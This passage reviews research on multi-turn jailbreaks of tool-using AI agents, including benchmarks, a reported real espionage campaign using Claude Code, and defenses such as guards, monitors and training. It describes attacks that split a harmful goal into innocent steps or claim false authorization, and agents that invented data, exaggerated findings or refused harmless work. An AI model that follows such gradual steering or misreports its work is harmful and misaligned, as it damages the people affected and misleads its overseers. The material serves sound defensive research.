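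The benchmark has 483 cases. Of these, 390 come from four detailed environments (banking, travel, office work and spam filtering) and the rest from 62 simpler ones. GPT-4.1 scores the agent's progress toward the final call from −3 to 3, and only a 3 counts as success.

Averaged over eight agents, attacks succeeded 80.0% of the time on the first live turn and 91.2% within three turns. The agents refused in at most 3.5% of cases.

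The judge checks whether the agent made the final call, but relies on GPT-4.1's judgment, from when it planned the chain, that the call is harmful. If some chains aren't harmful, an agent that completes them is just completing a legitimate task. Li, He and colleagues acknowledge the risk of using one model family to plan, attack and judge, and list human validation as future work.

### A user who adapts

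*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) runs the whole conversation live. Its system, STING, starts from AgentHarm, a public set of harmful agent tasks that normally come as single messages. It uses 44 tasks, each worded four ways, for a total of 176 prompts.

Gemini 3 Pro invents a harmless-looking persona and divides the task into phases. An attacker model, Qwen3-Next, then pursues one phase at a time. After each reply from the agent, one judge looks for a refusal and another checks whether the phase is complete. The attacker uses their feedback to try again or move on. It can try up to ten plans per prompt, with ten turns each.

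To get the agent to delete the lease, the attacker might pose as a new office manager who has to free up disk space. If the agent asked whether anyone still needed the lease, the attacker would have to answer in character. In STAC's prewritten turns, the attacker never has to answer such questions.

STING reports attack success and an AgentHarm score. An attack succeeds if the agent completes every phase of at least one plan. The AgentHarm score depends on handwritten checks of the agent's actions, such as whether it used the right tools in the right order and whether they had the expected effect. The table shows AgentHarm scores for English.

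| Target | Original single message | STING, up to 5 plans | STING, up to 10 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1% | 67.8% | 72.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2% | 57.2% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9% | 47.6% | 50.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3% | 29.7% | 34.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0% | 28.0% | 32.3% |

STING is scored on its best result across all the plans it tried, while the single message gets one attempt, so some of the gain must come from retries. For Gemini 3 Flash, five plans added only 1.7 points, well within the margin of error.

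Talokar and colleagues also measure how quickly attacks succeed. If D(s) is the share of prompts on which one of the first s plans has succeeded, their summary measure is

RMJD = D(1) + D(2) + … + D(S)

where S is the maximum number of plans. (RMJD stands for restricted mean jailbreak discovery.) Suppose two office agents both lose the lease in 60% of tests within three plans. If the first plan accounts for all the losses on one agent, its RMJD is 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.8. If the other agent's losses build up from 20% to 40% to 60%, its RMJD is 1.2. The final success rates are the same, but the first agent is easier to attack.

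Talokar and colleagues use the same approach to compare languages, estimating the chance that the next plan succeeds after all earlier ones have failed, relative to English. GPT-5.1 showed no clear difference in Chinese, French, Ukrainian, Hindi, Urdu or Telugu. Gemini 3 Flash was easier to attack in French, Ukrainian and Urdu, while Qwen3-Next was harder to attack in Hindi and Telugu. These agents did not show the pattern found in earlier chatbot studies, where models were more vulnerable in languages with less training data.

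In Hindi and Telugu, Qwen3-Next often made the required tool calls but got results that didn't achieve the goal, so its apparent resistance may not have been caution.

### The same task in one message and in several

MT-AgentRisk gives the cleanest comparison between single messages and conversations. Li, Yu and colleagues collected 365 harmful tasks, mostly from existing benchmarks, in *Unsafer in Many Turns* (2026). The agent works in a web browser for 140 tasks, the note-taking app Notion for 15, and a command line, a file system and a database for 70 each.

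Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote each task as a script of two to seven user messages, averaging 3.2. The researchers reviewed every script to make sure it kept the original harmful goal. About 30% of the scripts use decomposition. The other 70% keep the harmful step whole but disguise it, for example with a new name. Renaming the lease on turn 2 does this, because the later request no longer has to mention the lease.

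MT-AgentRisk doesn't fully simulate a user, because its scripts don't change in response to the agent. It runs the single-message request and the multi-turn script once each, with the same agent and tools. GPT-4.1 then labels each run as completed, refused or failed.

The share of completed tasks rose by an average of 16 percentage points across six agents. It increased from about 45% to 72% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 37% to 51% for GPT-5.2, and from 80% to 89% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

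The next table puts the three benchmarks side by side. The STAC row covers only the 390 cases in its four detailed environments.

| Test | One message | Several turns | What else the multi-turn attack gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | 72.8% | 95.1% | A prepared history and up to three live turns |
| STING, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0% | 32.3% | The best result from up to ten plans |
| MT-AgentRisk, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.7% | 72% | No extra attempts |

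The percentages in different rows aren't comparable, since STING's are average scores and the others are success rates. In STAC, the agent carried out nearly three-quarters of the final goals when they were requested in a single message, so many of them probably didn't look harmful.

Even in MT-AgentRisk, the scripts change both the wording of a request and the number of turns. Condensing each script into one message, as Ha and colleagues did with chat attacks, would help separate the two effects.

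Some evidence suggests that the length of an attack itself affects whether it succeeds against an agent. On 70 tasks, Li, Yu and colleagues stretched the attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to ten turns, and its completion rate rose from 14.3% to 58.6%. In another version, they left the attack messages unchanged and inserted unrelated errands between them. Success also rose, but by less. The errands don't disguise the attack any further, so the agent may have lost track of how the earlier steps fit together.

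### Willing to act, or able to finish?

An attack on an agent can fail because the agent refuses or because it makes a mistake. Only a refusal is evidence of safety. The success rate combines the two:

success rate = share not refused × share completed among those not refused

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on MT-AgentRisk, the published rates and changes give these figures:

| Version | Completed | Refused | Failed | Completed among those not refused |
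|---|---|---|---|---|
| One message | 44.7% | 43.6% | 11.7% | 79% |
| Several turns | 71.8% | 15.5% | 12.7% | 85% |

If the refusal rate alone had changed, the agent would have completed 67% of the multi-turn tasks (0.845 × 0.79). So about 22 of the 27 extra points come from fewer refusals, and the other five from completing more of the tasks it attempted. This split is approximate because the tasks it refused in one version may have been easier or harder than the rest.

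A weak agent can look safe if researchers report only attack success. In STAC, Magistral Small had by far the lowest attack success rate on the first live turn, 46.2%, but it refused only 3.1% of the time. Li, He and colleagues attribute the low attack success rate to a lack of capability. A more capable version of the same agent could therefore be more dangerous even if it refused just as often.

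Qwen3-Next and GPT-5.1 are about equally capable on AgentHarm's harmless tasks, scoring 79.2% and 77.8%. Under STING's attacks, Qwen3-Next scored 72.7% on harmful tasks and GPT-5.1 scored 34.1%, a large difference that is more likely to reflect willingness than skill. The harmful scores are the best of up to ten plans, so they exaggerate how willing each agent is in a typical conversation.

A judge can also record success when the agent has taken no action. Some of STING's targets completed a phase by answering from their own knowledge instead of using a tool. For example, an office agent might produce a convincing summary of a standard lease without opening the file. GPT-5.1 completed every phase on 49.8% of the prompts that didn't name the tools, but its AgentHarm score on those prompts was only 31.4%.

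Checking the agent's actions helps confirm the judge's verdicts. Li, Yu and colleagues applied keyword rules to the logs of runs that their judge had marked as completed. The rules agreed with the judge about 95% of the time, and human reviewers agreed about 94% of the time. These checks don't measure how many successes the judge missed, because they covered only runs it had marked as completed.

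### How realistic are the users?

Annotators found HAICOSYSTEM's simulated users believable in 92% of the episodes they checked. But a believable user isn't necessarily a typical attacker, and Zhou and colleagues warn against treating simulated users as full replacements for people.

STAC's simulated user has much more information than most attackers would. In the main benchmark, it can see the available tools, the data and the initial state of the environment. In the lease example, it could see every file in the office before the conversation began. That much access is realistic when a company tests its own agent or when the attacker is an insider.

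Li, He and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 with working file and browser tools. This time the attacker saw only descriptions of the tools and had to discover the rest. On 32 tasks, attacks with prepared chains succeeded 35.5% of the time, and attacks improvised from the goal alone succeeded 12.5% of the time. Since 35.5% isn't a whole number of tasks out of 32, some runs may be missing. Attacks on the main benchmark succeeded more than 90% of the time, but the tasks were different, so the attacker's limited knowledge may not explain the whole drop.

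Knowing only the tools' names seems to be a smaller advantage. In STING, including the names in the task description raised the AgentHarm score by a relative 8.5% on average.

A small study in *Unsafer in Many Turns* provides the best evidence that model-written attacks resemble human ones. Four red-team experts each split 25 harmful tasks into several messages, told only to make the attack as successful as possible. They hadn't seen the researchers' attack categories or scripts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 39% of the tasks when they were given as single messages and 93% when the experts' scripts were used. On a different set of 100 tasks, model-written scripts raised the rate from 44% to 88%. The two kinds of script seem about equally effective, but neither could react to the agent, so the study doesn't compare people with adaptive attackers.

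A real office would probably have a backup of the lease, or ask someone to confirm before the agent emptied a folder. A test without these protections can exaggerate the damage even if it correctly measures the agent's willingness. The agents tested in these three benchmarks are also dated, with none newer than late 2025.

### A real campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes real attackers using some of the same methods. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an operation by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it identifies as Chinese and state-sponsored. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organizations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

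The attackers' system used decomposition, dividing the work into technical tasks that each "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". Some instances of Claude coordinated the work, and others carried out individual tasks without context that revealed the malicious purpose. The attackers also used reframing, claiming to be employees of legitimate security companies who were testing defenses.

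Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as moving from scouting a network to breaking into it. Even when Claude complied, it sometimes exaggerated its findings or invented data, including login details that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

The case resembles STAC only in part. Copying a file is innocent in almost any office, but testing someone's network for weaknesses is legitimate only with permission, so the attack depended on a false claim of permission. Anthropic calls this role-play the key to getting Claude to take part. The report doesn't describe gradual escalation from harmless conversation to a harmful request. It also gives no count of refused or failed attempts, so it can't be used to check any benchmark's success rate.

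The role-play worked long enough for the group to launch its campaign. According to Anthropic, the sustained nature of the attack, which no single task would have revealed, eventually triggered detection.

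## How can tool-using agents be trained or guarded against gradual steering?

In the lease example, the office agent destroyed the last copy of a signed lease by carrying out four ordinary requests. A developer could train the agent on attacks like this, have it consider the whole trajectory before each action, or have a separate guard check the trajectory. How much of this is necessary depends on how well the agent's safety training for chat protects it when it uses tools.

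### Does safety training for chat carry over to tools?

Refusal behavior in conversation seems to carry over only partly to tool use. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compares how models refuse with and without tools. With tools, the models still hold much of the information that a request is harmful, but they refuse at a different threshold, and small disturbances disrupt their refusals more easily. Much of the change appears as soon as the model can see a tool, before anyone tells it to act.

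Long runs of tool calls add to the problem. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found that agents that work with images refused harmful requests less often as they made more tool calls. Repeating the original request made every tested model more likely to refuse, so the tool results had probably distracted the models from it. Repeating the request wouldn't help in the lease example, because the original request was only to make a copy.

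A written refusal may not stop the action either. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a model refused in its text but still made the forbidden tool call.

These findings compare chat with tool use rather than different sets of training data. A direct test would be to train a model only on chat attacks and then attack it as an agent. The closest evidence is indirect. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes preference training on simulated tool tasks for four models that had already had safety training. The new training made them considerably safer, and 84% of the gain survived later training for helpfulness. The earlier training had therefore left a lot of room for improvement, at least on these tasks, which tested for accidents rather than attacks.

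### Labeling an agent's trajectory

In a chat attack, the developer can find the harmful reply and replace it. In an agent's trajectory, the developer has to find the first unsafe action. If Wₜ is again the state of the environment after turn t, one simple definition is

t* = the smallest t for which Wₜ breaks the rule

In the lease example, t* is 4, when the agent empties the scratch folder. The last safe alternative is an action the agent could still have taken from W₃, while one copy remained. A training example that starts after W₃ would teach the agent to refuse after the damage is done.

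People delete duplicates all the time, and an agent trained to refuse to do so would be irritating to work with. This is a reason not to train the agent to refuse at turn 3, where a cautious developer might place the mistake because the agent deleted the original and left the only copy in a scratch folder.

The label also has to say what the agent should do instead:

| Correction on turn 4 | If the user is honest | If the user is the attacker |
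|---|---|---|
| Refuse to empty the folder | The cleanup doesn't get done | The lease survives |
| Ask whether to delete the lease too | The user notices the mistake | The attacker says yes |
| Move the lease, then empty the folder | The cleanup gets done | The lease survives |

Finishing the harmless part is best here. Asking helps against accidents and planted instructions, but it gives a malicious user another chance to lie.

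Recent training methods cover different parts of this table. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) makes refusal one of the agent's tools. The agent plans, optionally checks the proposed action for risks such as irreversible effects, and then acts or refuses. Reinforcement learning scores the whole trajectory, so the agent must learn from that score when a check is worthwhile. *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards an agent for refusing malicious requests without calling any tool, for proceeding with harmless ones, and for asking the user to approve certain sensitive calls. *ToolHazard* (2026) rewards the agent for finishing the user's task while ignoring instructions planted in the environment. This setting is close to the last row of the table, except that the user is honest.

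None of these clearly trains an agent against a simulated user who steers it over several messages. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) comes closest, because it trains an attacker and an agent together on multi-turn tool use. The attacker first learns to build tasks, each with a user request and a matching set of tools, and then both models improve through GRPO. User jailbreaks are one of its six attack types, but the turns are exchanges between the agent and its tools, and the attacker seems to set up each task in advance rather than converse with the agent.

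### Telling the agent to consider the whole history

The easiest way to make an agent consider the whole trajectory is to instruct it to. Li, He and colleagues tested several defenses that relied on the agent's instructions rather than retraining. They ran them against STAC's attacks, which allow up to three live turns. The table shows how often attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded.

| Defense | What it adds | After one live turn | After three |
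|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.4% | 93.4% |
| Spotlighting | Marks the user's text | 85.3% | 92.5% |
| Failure modes | Lists ten kinds of mistake to avoid | 85.1% | 93.2% |
| Summarization | Has the agent summarize the user's overall intent | 79.3% | 87.0% |
| Reasoning | Has the agent weigh harms and benefits before each call | 58.6% | 86.7% |
| ToolShield | Adds lessons from earlier attacks | 68.5% | 78.1% |

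The reasoning prompt had the largest effect at first, when the agent refused 29.8% of the time, but the refusal rate fell to 5.8% by the third turn. ToolShield's protection lasted longer, although its lessons came from attacks in the same environments. On three other agents, the four defenses other than ToolShield left the final attack success rate between 74.3% and 92.5%.

Li, He and colleagues also gave the attacker the exact text of the defense and told it to get around the defense. The attacker's final success rate fell by 7 to 10 points because it replaced its natural-sounding requests with obvious tricks such as hypothetical framing. This drop gives developers little reassurance, since a better attacker could ignore the text whenever it didn't help and so would do at least as well with it as without it.

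### ReDiR: conditioning each action on the trajectory

ReDiR, the method that Dai, Ji and colleagues proposed in August 2026, builds the history into the way the agent generates its next action. It relies on the fact that a model may refuse a goal when it sees the goal plainly, even if it would carry out the same goal in pieces. Training works like this:

1. The developer runs the agent through a multi-turn attack and stops just before it answers the last request. Runs in which the harm has already happened are thrown out.
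2. The same model sees the whole task as one explicit request, such as "destroy every copy of the signed lease". It writes eight replies, and the developer keeps one that safely ends the job.
3. That reply becomes the target for the original trajectory. If the agent already stops correctly there, no correction is necessary. If it decides correctly but doesn't issue the command that ends the job, training corrects only the command.
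4. An encoder, which is the same model with a small set of extra weights, compresses the trajectory into eight vectors. The agent receives these along with the trajectory when it writes its next action.

Only the encoder learns, while the agent's own weights stay fixed. If H is the trajectory, Z the eight vectors and y the target reply, training minimizes

−Σ wⱼ log π(yⱼ | H, Z, y₁…yⱼ₋₁) + 3 × D

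where the first term is a weighted average over the parts of the reply that need correcting. The weight wⱼ is 4 for the first 16 tokens of the reasoning and for the tokens that stop the job, and 1 elsewhere. D measures how far the agent's behavior on harmless tasks has moved from the original model's. In use, the encoder rereads the trajectory before every action.

Dai and colleagues took their training examples from 55 file-system tasks in MT-AgentRisk. The table shows attack success in the benchmark's other eight domains, such as its database and websites, which they did not use for training. MAGE, one of the rival defenses, keeps a separate safety memory and uses a second model to assess each pending action.

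| Agent | No defense | ToolShield | MAGE | ReDiR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 59.0% | 51.9% | 25.4% | 6.1% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 41.0% | 26.1% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 63.4% | 49.2% | 33.6% | 6.8% |

The paper's headline figure, success rates below 8%, covers all 365 tasks, including the 55 used in training. This makes little difference, because the results on the unseen domains are about as good. Dai and colleagues also used a small set of tasks, some from two of the "unseen" domains, to choose settings such as the number of vectors. But on Qwen, the success rate in the other six domains works out to 5.8%, so the tuning doesn't explain the result.

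The comparison disadvantages ToolShield, which normally explores each new tool to collect safety lessons but here could learn only from the file-system tasks.

ReDiR didn't refuse any of 50 harmless tasks, while MAGE refused five. With only 50 tasks, the true rate of unnecessary refusals could still be around 6%. On AgentDojo, a test of instructions planted in tool results, ReDiR raised the share of harmless work completed from 83.5% to 88.7% on Qwen and lowered it by one or two points on the other agents. But ReDiR was much weaker against the attacks in that test, lowering their success rate on Qwen from 20.7% to 13.1%. MAGE lowered it to 1.2% but completed much less of the harmless work.

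ReDiR teaches agents only one safe behavior, which is to stop. An agent trained this way would probably save the lease by abandoning the cleanup, not by moving the lease first. ReDiR also needs a model that sometimes refuses the explicit request. STAC's agents carried out most of the final goals even when asked in a single message, so they would produce fewer safe replies to learn from.

Learning from a stronger model's replies may not fix this. In a small test with 30 harmful tasks, no attacks succeeded when Qwen3.5 9B learned from its own replies, but 36.7% succeeded when it learned from replies by Kimi K2.5, a more capable model. Dai and colleagues suggest that the vectors can more easily steer a model toward replies it might have written itself.

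They also tried to hide the attack by inserting up to eight harmless requests before the last one. The attack's overall success rate stayed between 6.7% and 10%, although the number of successful attacks on the ten file-system tasks rose from zero to two or three. The inserted requests were fixed in advance, so this test doesn't show how well ReDiR would work against an attacker trained to beat it.

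### Checking the trajectory with a separate guard

A separate guard can work with agents whose weights the developer can't access. But the usual guards for chat are nearly useless for protecting agents. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 scored 7.3 out of 100 on ATBench, a collection of long agent trajectories.

Pham and colleagues' own guard, UniGuard, is a small model trained on 1,000 safety cases, each written as a prompt, a reply, a conversation, an agent's trajectory and a trajectory with several agents. It learns to label each one safe or unsafe and to give different forms of the same case similar internal representations. In the lease example, a plain request to destroy the lease and a record of an agent doing so should have similar representations.

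The scores below are F1 scores, calculated as 2PR / (P + R), where precision P is the share of flagged trajectories that are unsafe and recall R is the share of unsafe trajectories that the guard flags.

| Guard | ATBench score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, the chat guard UniGuard started from | 9.83 |
| UniGuard | 66.40 |
| UniGuard without conversations in its training data | 66.32 |
| UniGuard without single-agent trajectories | 62.35 |
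| UniGuard without the training on similar representations | 42.58 |
| AgentDoG 4B, a guard built for agent trajectories | 71.10 |

Removing the single-agent trajectories lowered performance by about four points, while removing the conversations had almost no effect. This suggests that a guard learns little about agents from conversations that it can't learn from trajectories. But the four-point drop doesn't measure how much worse a guard trained only on chat would perform, because the multi-agent trajectories stayed in the data. The single-agent trajectories also made up nearly half of the training examples, so part of the drop may come from having less data.

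The absolute F1 scores also need some caution, because a guard that flags every trajectory scores 66.7 on a test where half of them are unsafe. A score near that level is a poor measure of the guard's usefulness unless the false alarm rate is also reported.

ATBench also tests verdicts on complete trajectories. To save the lease, a guard would have to recognize the danger from the first three turns and the pending request, before the agent emptied the folder.

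### Watching for changes inside the agent

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, look for that danger in the agent's own internal representations. Their monitor, DART, compares the representation before and after each new message or tool result. From examples of harmful and harmless trajectories, it learns a direction u in which the representation tends to move during attacks. If hₜ is the representation before item t arrives, the item's score is

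rₜ = (hₜ₊₁ − hₜ) · u

and DART raises an alarm when the running total passes a threshold. Suppose the four requests about the lease score 0.4, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.7, and the threshold is 2. No request comes close by itself, but the total reaches 2.2 on the fourth, before the agent has emptied the folder.

Small movements in harmless trajectories also add up, so DART removes from u the average harmless movement and the main ways harmless movements vary. This correction matters most when only a few items are harmful. On ASEval, where attackers plant instructions in otherwise ordinary trajectories, it raised the share of attacks caught from 7–40% to 60–85%, depending on the model.

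After an alarm, DART adds a reminder that names the item with the highest score, and the agent reconsiders its next action. On MT-AgentRisk, DART caught every attack and raised false alarms in 12% of harmless conversations on average. Attack success fell from 84% to 25%, and the share of harmless conversations that ended without a refusal fell from 93% to 85%. These figures aren't comparable with ReDiR's, because Wang, Zhang and colleagues count an attack as successful whenever the agent's final reply isn't a refusal, so an agent that deleted the lease and then refused to continue would count as a successful defense.

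DART caught every attack, so the remaining 25% must come from agents that complied despite the reminder. Qwen3 14B and Qwen3 32B did so about half the time.

### Safety reminders after a jailbreak

Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Context Lingers*, tested such reminders by stopping eight agents just before an important action. They gave each agent either a neutral reminder to review the remaining work or one that also asked it to consider safety and permissions. Half the runs kept a jailbreak prompt in the history and half had a harmless substitute, but the histories were otherwise identical.

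The agents reacted very differently to the reminders. Qwen3 14B carried out the unauthorized action under both reminders in 85.7% of cases, compared with 1.0% for Qwen3.6 27B. The low figure for Qwen3.6 27B doesn't prove that the safety reminder worked, since an agent that behaves safely under both reminders also gets a low score. In 19.3% of cases, Gemma 3 12B finished the legitimate work safely only after the safety reminder. In 13.1% of cases, the safety reminder made Mistral Small 24B fail a harmless task that it otherwise completed.

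These rates combine runs with and without the jailbreak prompt, so they show how much the agents differ but not how much harm the prompt did. The evidence that a hostile context changes how agents respond to later feedback comes from the models' internal layers. The safety reminder mainly affected the last few layers, and that effect depended on whether the jailbreak prompt was still in the history.

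The DART results fit this pattern. Qwen3 14B often ignored DART's reminders too. A Mistral model of the same size as the one in this study followed them in every attack, but it also refused much more harmless work. A developer should therefore test a reminder on the particular agent that will receive it, with a hostile history already in its context. Blocking the pending tool call wouldn't depend on the agent following a reminder, but every false alarm would interrupt legitimate work.
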